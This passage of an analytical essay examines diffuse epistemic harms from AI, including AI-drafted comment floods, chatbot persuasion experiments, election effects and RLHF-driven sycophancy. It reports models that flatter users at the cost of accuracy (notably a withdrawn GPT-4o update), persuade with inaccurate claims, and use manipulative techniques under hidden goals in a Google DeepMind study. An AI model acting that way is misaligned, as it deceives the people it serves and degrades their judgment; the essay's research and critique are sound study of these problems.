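Congested bureaucracy is the clearest example of diffuse harm on the list, because it can happen even when nothing is wrong with any of the submissions. Many agencies invite public comments before they make a rule, and are often legally required to process them all. When a good letter took an evening to write, the effort limited the number of letters to what the staff could read. It also let officials infer that the writer of a long, well-argued letter probably knew or cared about the subject.

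Suppose 20,000 residents each ask a chatbot to turn a sincere opinion into a letter. If an official spends three minutes on each, the letters take 1,000 hours to read, which is more than half a working year. The agency could use AI to sort them, but then the system's errors would help decide who gets heard. It could try to detect machine-written text, but a detector strict enough to catch most of it would also reject letters people wrote themselves, and light editing defeats many detectors. It could also require complicated forms or charge for faster handling, but that would favour organisations with lawyers and money. Meanwhile, each side in the dispute has a reason to send more letters so that officials notice its view.

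The February draft illustrates the problem with one citizen who generates thousands of comments. That looks like ordinary misuse, and an AI provider could perhaps spot the account. The March draft has a harder example, in which the agency has verified that every letter comes from a real person. Officials may still misread the public, because a polished letter no longer shows how much its sender knows or cares.

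Something similar, though less innocent, happened in southern California. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles, voted seven to five against rules to phase out gas furnaces and water heaters. The board usually receives a handful of comments on an agenda item. According to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, it received more than 20,000 opposing these rules through CiviClick, a company that sells AI-powered advocacy software.

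The evidence does not fully support the headline. Nobody has established how the campaign used AI. CiviClick's chief executive says it contacted more than half a million people, and 20,000 willing signatories would be only about 4% of them. When the agency's staff asked a small sample of senders whether they had written, five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the letters. If many senders would have given that answer, the campaign was impersonation, which is already a recognised form of misuse, but five replies are far too few to tell. CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026) describes a request for an official inquiry.

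The letters may not have decided the vote either. Almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, according to the consultant who ran the campaign, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. Still, agency insiders thought the letters almost certainly influenced the board. Even if every sender had been genuine, the board would have had to guess whether the letters reflected widespread public opposition or an efficient mailing campaign.

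### Adaptation and alignment

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues consider two objections. One, in the tradition of the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that societies adapt without anyone planning it. Institutions developed new procedures after the printing press and the internet arrived, and may do so again. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reply that institutions may now have only years to do what once took decades. They add that AI may weaken the capacity to adapt, because wealth concentrated by AI can erode the political organisation that a society needs to correct itself.

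This reply shows only that adaptation could fail. An agency can count distinct arguments instead of letters, or check a random sample of the signatories. The March draft also describes a case in which adaptation worked. When deepfake advertisements impersonating public figures spread in Taiwan, 447 randomly selected citizens deliberated in 44 online rooms and recommended making platforms liable for them. The resulting law had support from several parties, and impersonation advertisements fell by 94% within a year. But Taiwan succeeded because people identified the problem and designed a response, so the case is a poor argument for leaving such problems unstudied.

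The other objection is that good enough alignment would prevent these harms. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues answer that a perfectly aligned model would still make it easy to overwhelm a comment system, and that current alignment methods cause some of the trouble by narrowing what models express. They are right about comments, since a model that serves each resident faithfully will write all 20,000 letters. Their point about narrowing is weaker, because a believer in alignment can reply that a model that flattens public debate isn't well aligned yet, and that developers should train it for variety. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect such training to reduce consistency and safety somewhat. The disagreement is then largely about whether a model should follow only its user's wishes or also take account of everyone affected by how it treats all its users.

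### Who is responsible for a tiny contribution?

If no single letter does noticeable damage, it is hard to say who is responsible for the flood of letters. Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, defines a collective harm case as one in which things get worse if enough people act in a certain way, though no single act makes a difference. According to the inefficacy argument, nobody in such a case has an outcome-based reason to refrain. Edmonds, in *Thought experiment 11*, gives the example of a lawn that looks the same after one person crosses it at night but would not survive if everyone did so.

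The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a more disturbing case in 1984. At first, a thousand torturers each have one victim, and each turns up the current on that victim a thousand times, in steps too small to feel. Then they become what Parfit calls the "harmless torturers". Each presses a button once, which turns up the current by one such step on all thousand victims. The victims end up in the same agony, yet each torturer can truthfully say that nobody noticed what he did.

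One answer is that a small contribution has a small chance of a large effect. *Consequentialism and Individual Impact* (2011) explains the philosopher Shelly Kagan's arithmetic. If a shop orders chickens in batches of N, a customer who buys one has a 1/N chance of triggering an order for N more, so the expected effect is 1/N × N, or one chicken. Kagan (2011) extends the argument to cases like Parfit's. If a thousand steps take a victim from comfort to agony, some step must make a difference that matters, and each torturer risks taking that step.

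Julia Nefsky replied to Kagan that same year, arguing that there may be no such step. Pain may become severe without a sharp boundary, just as no particular grain turns a scattering of sand into a heap. In later work, Nefsky argues that an act can contribute to an outcome without being superfluous, even if it makes no difference on its own. Walsh, writing in a student journal, accepts this but doubts that it gives each individual a duty, and assigns the responsibility to the group.

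The California rules themselves dealt with an older diffuse harm, air pollution. They covered about ten million appliances and would have kept six tons of nitrogen oxides out of the air each day, or roughly half a gram per appliance. No householder could detect the effect of half a gram, but the agency estimated the rules would avert nearly 2,500 premature deaths, about one for every 4,000 appliances. The total can be estimated even though no death can be traced to a particular heater. The agency's solution was to charge manufacturers, distributors and installers and set them sales targets, without deciding whether any household was to blame.

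Kagan's arithmetic is reassuring when applied to a single chatbot answer. Help with a sincere letter takes three minutes of an official's time and gives a resident a hearing, which seems a fair exchange, so the model should help. A letter sent in the name of someone who never saw it takes the same time but gives no resident a hearing. The further loss, when officials can no longer tell what letters mean, is harder to deal with. No single letter makes that loss noticeably worse, and Nefsky's doubts about a sharp threshold apply here.

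A model's developer makes choices that affect every conversation at once, rather than deciding letter by letter. It chooses, for instance, whether the model asks users what they think before drafting their opinions, and whether it will write a thousand variants for one account. The developer is therefore more like a torturer of the bad old days, who turned the dial a thousand times and could not plead that each turn was small, than like one of the harmless torturers. The comparison is only about how small effects add up, since a chatbot's answers mostly do good.

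How much one company can achieve depends on the harm. If it refused to draft mass comments, campaigners could go to a competitor and submit about as many. Harm from a company's own defaults is less likely to move to a competitor. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) puts OpenAI's share of chatbot users at around 60% at the end of 2025. By changing one model, a company of that size could noticeably affect the variety of what people read. Where customers would switch, Zwetsloot and Dafoe's remedy of common rules makes more sense than blaming whichever company supplied the text.

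### Diffuse harm and the five criteria

OpenAI's five criteria for tracking a capability can be used to test whether diffuse harm fits the existing approach to catastrophic misuse. The comment flood meets the plausibility criterion because the letters could mislead a board about what the public wants, and the board could then drop a pollution rule that would have saved lives.

Diffuse epistemic harm might even be severe enough to meet OpenAI's bar, since thousands of deaths would qualify. By the air agency's estimate, a campaign that single-handedly defeated the California rules would have caused nearly 2,500 deaths. But nobody has shown that this campaign defeated the rules on its own, and a board may reject a life-saving rule for honest reasons such as cost. Most floods of comments will also concern smaller matters, so someone would have to argue for severity case by case.

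People could overload an agency without advanced AI. After the 2020 election, activists swamped American election offices with public records requests, and Maricopa County in Arizona had to divert staff from running elections. But OpenAI's wording also covers outcomes that a given actor could not previously achieve, or that were not previously possible at a given cost. One person can now produce thousands of different, plausible letters for almost nothing, so overloading an agency this way probably counts as net new.

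The flood most clearly fails OpenAI's measurability criterion, which requires a test of the model that closely tracks the potential for harm. How well a model writes letters reveals little about whether those letters will paralyse an agency, because that depends on how many people use the model, how many officials read the letters and the rules for comments. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues propose simulations in which AI agents play the public, to find the volume at which officials can no longer separate signal from noise. These simulations would test the comment system rather than the model, so the same model could produce different results at two agencies.

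The harm also usually doesn't meet the requirement that it be instantaneous or irremediable. It builds up slowly, a board can vote again, and an agency can redesign its procedures. The harm would more plausibly be irremediable if it reached the institutions that have to notice and repair it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues fear this, but their Taiwanese example suggests that feasible remedies still exist.

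Diffuse harm can fail the criteria and still be a safety matter. Pollution from gas heaters would fail them too, because it is old, slow and remediable, yet people still consider it a safety issue. The criteria make more sense as a way to identify dangers that a company can reduce by holding back a model. Delaying the next model would do little about floods of comments, since existing models already write good letters. OpenAI similarly argues for handling persuasion outside the framework because many of the risks of persuasion need solutions at the level of society. This is a good argument against making diffuse harm a release condition, but it leaves open whether such harm belongs in the field of AI safety or deserves research money.

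On a more critical reading, the criteria were bound to miss diffuse harm because they examine one model at a time. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) supports this reading by distinguishing safety from security. An international standard defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, whereas security means enforcing a policy that a system's owner has written. On these definitions, most of what companies call safety is security. Controls on a single component may lower real risks, but they cannot by themselves show that the risk from interactions between models, deployers and users is tolerable.

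Research papers have the same emphasis. Silva and Oduro found that safety papers usually define harm by what a model does, such as producing a forbidden output, rather than by who suffers. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers in their sample (1.3%) dealt with catastrophic risk, so the habit of studying models in isolation explains the widespread neglect of diffuse harm better than a preoccupation with catastrophe does.

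The critical reading is right about the effect of the criteria, but it doesn't show that they are badly designed for deciding when to release a model. Diffuse harm might also fit within OpenAI's framework, whose Research Categories include abilities that cause no direct harm but could undermine the safeguards against tracked dangers. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that AI can weaken the regulators and the public debate on which control of AI depends. If they are right, diffuse harm fits that description fairly well, although the safeguards OpenAI has in mind are mainly its own.

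### Harms that nobody records

Diffuse harm may also look unimportant because few people can see it. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the main public databases of AI incidents rely on news reports, which favour sudden, dramatic events covered in English over chronic and diffuse ones. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) reports the same bias in a study of 1,331 incidents involving children. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) warns that cases of damage to knowledge are probably missed when people's misplaced deference to AI builds up without any distinct failure.

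Mengesha and colleagues show how large the gap between recorded and estimated harm can be. They looked for conversations in which an American sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them. After they removed duplicates and general reports, one large database contained one case for 2024 and three for 2025. Using figures that OpenAI had published about its own users, and assuming that other chatbots behave similarly, they estimated that there were about 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

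The estimate is rough, and most of those conversations did not end in a death. But it shows a trend that no newspaper could have reported. Conversations about suicide or self-harm tripled, from about 4 million to 12 million, while the share that went badly fell from about 60% to a third. Chatbots became safer per conversation, but the total number of bad conversations grew. Deaths and lawsuits at least alerted the public to this problem, whereas a gradual loss of variety in political argument produces no deaths or lawsuits to draw attention to it.

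The law requires little reporting of diffuse harm. Mengesha and colleagues note that the reporting duties in California, and from 2027 in New York, cover only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control, and do not require public disclosure. Europe's law reaches further, but its definition of a serious incident still leaves out much that most people would consider serious. If the measurability criterion excludes diffuse harm for lack of good measures, that is partly because nobody has had to collect the data.

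This argument has limits, since a harm may be missing from the records because it is rare. An advocate who treats every gap as a sign of hidden damage can never be proved wrong. In such cases, Mengesha and colleagues sensibly decline to give an estimate if the plausible range spans more than a factor of a hundred.

People outside the platforms can also detect diffuse harm. Journalists uncovered the California campaign through public records, and researchers can run surveys and experiments. AI companies see only some of what happens. A company can count the comments its model drafted but cannot see how they affected the agency that received them. The agency cannot tell which model wrote the comments, or whether the people who signed them ever held the opinions they contain.

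## Persuasion and manipulation: what the experiments show

Researchers can directly test one possible source of epistemic harm, persuasion by chatbots. They ask people what they believe, have them talk to a chatbot set up to change their minds, and then ask again. More than 100,000 people have taken part in such experiments, which leave little doubt that chatbots can persuade people in a laboratory. It is much less clear whether they can swing an election, or when their persuasion counts as harm.

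Persuasion, in the ordinary good sense, changes a person's mind by offering reasons and evidence, and it may improve their reasoning. Manipulation changes a person's mind by bypassing or exploiting their reasoning, for instance by stirring up groundless fear or inventing a deadline, and it always threatens good reasoning.

Persuasion and manipulation are hard to distinguish in experiments because researchers usually measure a change of opinion, which both can produce. Suppose a chatbot tells a voter that her local hospital will close under a candidate's budget. If the claim is true, she has a reason to vote against him, but if it is false, the chatbot has deceived her. The claim may also be true but misleading, because the same budget pays for a larger hospital two miles away. Her opinion could move by the same amount in each case. Counting suspicious techniques doesn't reliably identify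 manipulation either, since a warning about a real flood appeals to fear but also gives people a good reason to leave.

### How persuasive chatbots are

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, which covered 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with a model that argued for it, and rated their agreement again. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by almost 12 points compared with a control group. This figure is the average shift on the scale, not the percentage of people who changed sides. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained between 36% and 42% of the original effect.

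Larger models were more persuasive, but the gain was modest. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that ten times the computing power would add about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o of the same presumed size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after pretraining. The researchers also built a tool that predicted which of a dozen or more possible replies would change a person's mind the most. The tool raised the persuasive effect of a free model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as an earlier version of GPT-4o. Withholding the most advanced models would therefore do little to stop a determined campaign from using persuasive AI.

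Opinions about candidates are harder to move than opinions about policies. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had people talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election or the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. The effects on opposition voters in Canada and Poland were closer to 10 points. Roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so it is uncertain how far the results apply to a real campaign.

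*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. They included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some later trained with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

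| Persuader | Change in opinion compared with a neutral chat (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

No individual human persuader had a higher estimated effect than the average for AI. Participants could also give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to a canvasser gave 7 pence more.

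Most of these effects had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared. A lasting change of 1.9 points after one conversation is still notable, but it is about a seventh of the original effect.

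The AI's main advantage was speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than the coached debaters.

This may explain an earlier result that seems to conflict with theirs. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, ran two experiments with 10,417 people and found that chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign videos. The researchers had told the chatbots to listen, show understanding and build rapport, as good canvassers do. In a typical conversation, the chatbot wrote fewer than 300 words in total, about as many as Hackenburg's AI wrote in one reply.

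### Does it help to know the voter?

Many people fear that AI will learn each voter's weaknesses and tailor its arguments to them. Salvi and colleagues (2025) found some support for this fear in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, in which 900 people debated either a person or GPT-4. Some of the opponents were given basic facts about the participant, such as age and education. When GPT-4 had those facts, it was more persuasive than human opponents 64.4% of the time, excluding cases where the two were equally persuasive. Without the facts, its advantage was too small to distinguish from chance, according to an earlier version of the paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024).

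By contrast, the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalization had little effect. They tried several methods, including training on participants' demographics and political views, and these added only 0.43 points on average and never more than one point. The two studies measured different things, but Hackenburg's deserves more weight because it was much larger. Salvi and colleagues spread 900 people over twelve conditions, and their estimate of the increase in the odds of agreement ranges from 26% to 161%. Neither study tested an assistant that had interacted with the same person for years.

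### Facts, true and false

Chatbots seem to persuade mainly by supplying facts, or what look like facts. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Providing information was the most effective, and each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

The training and instructions that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. The 2026 experiments suggest that listeners are poor at guarding against inaccurate claims. The AI made about 37 checkable claims in a typical conversation, and the total number of claims was a better predictor of persuasion than the number of accurate ones. Participants' belief that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were wrong.

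It is hard to say whether this is manipulation, because the experiments do not establish why more claims persuade more. Hackenburg and colleagues offer several explanations. Each claim may add a little weight, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. A person persuaded in either way could be reasoning well. But people may also take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case, and a campaign could exploit that shortcut with many weak or invented claims.

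Models can also mislead people unevenly without anyone intending it. Lin and colleagues found that models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Two political scientists quoted in Nature Asia note that this happened even though the models were told to be truthful. A voter who used such a model to hear both sides would get less accurate information about one of them.

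### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tried to study manipulation separately from persuasion in general. They work for Google DeepMind, whose safety framework has a threshold for harmful manipulation. They distinguish a model's efficacy (how far it changes what people believe and do) from its propensity (how often it uses manipulative techniques). They think an attempt to manipulate someone wrongs that person even if it fails, so both need measuring.

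The nine experiments involved 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, or read a set of cards that favoured one option. The model had a hidden goal, such as steering people towards the riskier of two funds. Some participants talked to a version instructed to use manipulative techniques, while others talked to one given only the goal and an instruction not to deceive anyone. Afterwards, participants could act on their opinions, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

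To measure the model's propensity to manipulate, the researchers used another language model to look for eight manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt and false promises, in the policy conversations. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses from the version told to manipulate and in 8.8% of responses from the version that wasn't.

Yet the extra manipulation often did not change the outcome. In the policy experiments, both versions generally changed more minds than the cards did, and neither did significantly better than the other. But instructions to manipulate did strengthen people's existing views about investments and led more people to switch supplements. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, and disparaging other groups with more. These are correlations, and a model may appeal to guilt when somebody is already resisting.

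Separating propensity from efficacy is useful, but it does not distinguish manipulation from persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because it counts every change of mind, including those that followed a good argument. A developer that limited only efficacy would therefore penalize a model for persuading people of something true. Monitoring only manipulative techniques, however, would miss a model that misleads people with calm, plausible falsehoods.

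A single pass mark would also be hard to defend. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health, and participants in India responded differently from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that small harms to individuals could add up to a large harm to society, but they studied one conversation at a time and so could not test whether this happens.

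### Persuading people of the truth

The same abilities can correct false beliefs. In 2024 the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had about 2,200 Americans tell GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. The model answered that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered two months later. The result surprised many psychologists, who had thought that such beliefs met emotional needs and were nearly immune to argument.

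Later work by the same group attributes the effect to the facts the model provides, and another follow-up found that the effect persists when people think they are talking to a human expert. A chatbot can keep answering detailed points on many subjects, such as the melting temperature of steel, that a friend would have to look up. Other researchers have found that chatbots increase people's political knowledge about as much as an ordinary internet search does.

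Costello and other colleagues showed in 2026 that a model arguing for a conspiracy theory raised belief in it about as much as a model arguing against it lowered belief. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate information, it became much less effective at promoting conspiracies. A later corrective conversation reversed the increase in belief.

Truth therefore has some advantage, provided that the model's claims are true. Much of the responsibility for that falls on developers and whoever writes the model's instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues found that some models made more accurate claims than the human persuaders in their study and others made far less accurate ones, so low accuracy is not inevitable in conversations with a model.

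### The sceptical case

None of these experiments shows that AI changes many minds outside a laboratory, when people aren't paid to listen. Chen and colleagues tested this by advertising political conversations with a chatbot on Meta's platforms. Even with an offer of $1 for taking part, only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement (less than 1%) sent the chatbot more than one message.

They also estimated the cost of winning a vote. Recruiting people to talk to the chatbot cost between $2.39 and $3.68 per conversation. They assumed that every hundred conversations would win five lasting votes, so each vote would cost $48 to $74, compared with $100 for video advertisements. But they also assumed that advertisements have only 1% of their laboratory effect in the real world, while chatbots keep all of theirs. The median estimate from the experts they consulted was 14% for advertisements,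 which would lower the cost of advertising to about $7 per vote, far less than the cost of using the chatbot.

The sceptics make a similar argument about false stories and fake images. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. People who want false stories can already find more than they have time to read, and most other people rarely see any, so producing more does not create more readers. Better fakes may not matter much either, because a real photograph with a false caption often misleads people just as well.

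The 2024 elections seemed to prove the sceptics right. Many commentators had predicted that fake videos would cause chaos, but none appeared to have decided a major result. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 political uses of AI from that year's elections and found that about half were not meant to deceive anyone. Most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI.

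One good reply to part of this case is that AI may increase the reach of false content as well as its supply. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 false news stories (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). Real news outlets published some of the stories, which gave them an audience that a fake website would have struggled to find.

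People may also encounter political persuasion without seeking it out. Hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots each week, sometimes to ask about politics, without an advertisement to bring them there. Campaigns have also begun to send text messages that start a conversation with an AI if the voter replies. Few people want a political debate with a stranger's chatbot, as the sceptics say, but this matters less if they already have a chatbot on their phones for other reasons.

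An election can look normal even if AI has had some effect. Opinion polls with a three-point margin of error would not detect a half-point change, so the 2024 elections are good evidence against dramatic effects but not against small ones.

### The American midterms of 2026

Campaigns spent over 3,000 times as much on promoting AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterm elections as in 2024, and Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the advertisements, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). One of these advertisements showed a Democratic Senate candidate laughing at cards that read "Death to America", according to *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (Xinhua, 2026).

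Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that Republicans lost heavily despite the spending, and that the Democrat James Talarico, one of the candidates whom opponents faked most often, won a Senate seat in Texas. An election result cannot prove that the advertisements had no effect, since the Republicans might have lost by more without them, and campaigns tend to attack the opponents they fear. But the result fits what political scientists already knew, that nearly all advertisements have small effects. AI makes advertisements cheaper to produce but does not make viewers more interested in them.

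Campaigns also used AI to hold conversations, which are closer to what the laboratory studies tested. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes systems that can hold thousands of text conversations in a day, some of them meant to change voters' minds. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), a partner in a firm that sells such a service says that 5–10% of recipients reply and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. If so, between 0.5% and 2% of the people contacted have a long conversation. That share is low, even though sellers have a reason to quote flattering figures.

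More people consulted chatbots on their own initiative. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 8% of American adults had asked a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. Xinhua reports on a survey for a political consultants' foundation, which found that about 40% of voters had received election details through an AI search summary, though only 1% considered AI their most credible source. Most people who ask chatbots about politics want facts, such as the date of the election, but *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (McQue, 2026) reports that some chatbots recommend candidates.

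Ahmed, who helped to test the chatbots, reports that they consistently resisted conspiracy theories about elections, but that most could not recognise AI-generated images, even ones they had made themselves. Bode and Groome report that answers about when, where and how to vote were about 92–95% accurate, and less accurate in Spanish than in English. If 8% of adults each asked one such question, between 4,000 and 6,400 in every million adults would get a wrong answer. Few of them would lose their vote as a result, but wrong answers can cause this harm without any persuasion, and developers can reduce it by correcting them.

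### From a laboratory effect to an electorate

To see what a laboratory effect of about four points would mean for an actual election, suppose a campaign texts all one million people in an electorate, every one of whom votes. Suppose 1% of them have a long conversation with the AI, which is within the range that NPR's figures imply, and the conversations immediately win 4 votes for every 100 people who have one. This counts each point of Lin and colleagues' largest American effect as one vote per 100 people, which probably overstates the votes won.

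The campaign then has 10,000 conversations and gains 400 votes. If the election is a month away and a third of the effect lasts until then, 133 votes remain. If the other side's efforts cancel half of these, about 67 are left, or 0.007% of the electorate. The table shows the results under different assumptions.

| Scenario | Voters reached | Votes gained at first per 100 reached | Share that lasts | Share cancelled by opponents | Net votes per million |
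|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI text messages a month before the election | 1% | 4 | one third | half | 67 |
| The same messages on the eve of the election | 1% | 4 | all | half | 200 |
| Every voter has a long conversation a month before | 100% | 4 | one third | half | 6,667 |
| A popular chatbot slightly favours one side | 8% | 1 | all | none | 800 |
| AI search summaries slightly favour one side | 40% | 1 | all | none | 4,000 |

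Text messages alone would rarely change the result of an election. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of about six million. In an electorate of that size, the campaign in the top row would gain about 400 votes. Winning over an opponent's voter changes the margin by two, so the campaign could have changed the result only if more than about a third of those voters would otherwise have chosen the opponent. Few elections are that close. A campaign that started six months before the election would gain even fewer votes, since only about a seventh of the effect lasted that long in the 2026 study.

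Exposure matters more than persuasive skill. Doubling the persuasive power of the AI in the top row would gain another 67 votes per million, whereas reaching every voter would multiply the gain by a hundred. This supports the sceptics about campaign chatbots, but it also suggests that a widely used assistant with a slight bias could matter more than a very persuasive AI that few people use. The effect of an assistant's bias might not fade, because people keep using it, and rival campaigns would not know there was a bias to counter.

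However, the scenarios with a biased assistant depend on how many votes it would change, which nobody has measured. The assumed one vote per hundred users may be much too high, since most people ask only for facts. Developers could learn more by checking whether their models describe opposing candidates equally accurately, and outside researchers could randomly assign volunteers to different assistants in the months before an election.

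Votes are also an incomplete measure of epistemic harm. If two campaigns use equally persuasive AI, their effects on the result may cancel out, while voters still hear false claims from both. If each campaign held 10,000 conversations with 37 checkable claims in each, and one claim in ten were wrong, voters would hear 74,000 false claims in total. Journalists and opponents can answer a false television advertisement because it runs in public. These claims would be made in private conversations, and outsiders would not know which voters had heard them.

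## Shared AI assistants: flattery, dependence and sameness

In the persuasion experiments, the chatbot had instructions to argue for one side. An assistant can also change what people believe without such instructions. It may do so through sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, or through cognitive offloading, in which people hand mental tasks to a tool, including judging what to believe. A third effect is homogenization, which can happen when many people consult the same few models. None of these requires a bad actor. The same assistants can also inform people and help them agree, so the harms mean little until they are weighed against these benefits.

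### Why training rewards agreement

Developers turn a language model into an assistant partly by asking people which of two answers they prefer. A reward model learns to predict these preferences and scores new answers. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model gives those answers high scores.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this process, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In an idealized version, training changes the probability π of giving answer y to prompt x as follows:

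π′(y | x) ∝ π(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)).

Training makes an assistant agree with a user's false belief more often if answers that agree have a higher average value of exp(β · r) than answers that correct the user. Here r is the reward score and β is how strongly training favours high scores.

Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time before this training, and raters prefer the agreeing answer to the correction 60% of the time. If all agreeing answers get one score and all corrections another, training multiplies the odds of agreement by (0.6/0.4)^β. Agreement rises from 20% to 27% with β = 1, and to 65% with β = 5. A mild preference among raters can therefore make the model agree much more often. But even with β = 5, a model that initially agreed only 1% of the time would reach just 7%, so a model that already corrects the belief reliably has some protection.

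Shapira and colleagues found in experiments that reward models often gave higher scores to responses that agreed with the user, and that this changed the trained model's behaviour in every set-up they tried. They propose subtracting from the reward a penalty just large enough to stop sycophancy from increasing. A developer would still have to work out which users were wrong, or the penalty would also discourage the model from agreeing with users who were right.

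On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It started withdrawing the update four days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this behaviour to several adjustments that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This probably weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

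OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the users who tried the update early seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if its only evidence was rough measurements or testers' impressions. This standard of evidence is much looser than the measurability criterion in its Preparedness Framework. So at least one company has said it may hold back a model over a harm it cannot measure well.

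### What flattery does to users

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest experimental evidence of harm in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. In one test, they used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

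Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model. After a single conversation, those who had talked to the sycophantic model felt about 25% more strongly that they were in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the model more and were keener to use it again. In a separate experiment with imagined conflicts, believing that the advice came from a person rather than an AI made no detectable difference.

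Everyone in these experiments got advice, so the results don't show whether a flattering assistant is worse than none. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included a group that had no chat. The 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a pool of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger, and first said which way they were leaning. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for a user's leaning than against it, but people with opposite leanings still ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without the chatbot. Of 249 researchers surveyed for the paper, 82% had expected the chatbot to push them further apart. A version told to flatter more brought people together less, but still did not drive them apart.

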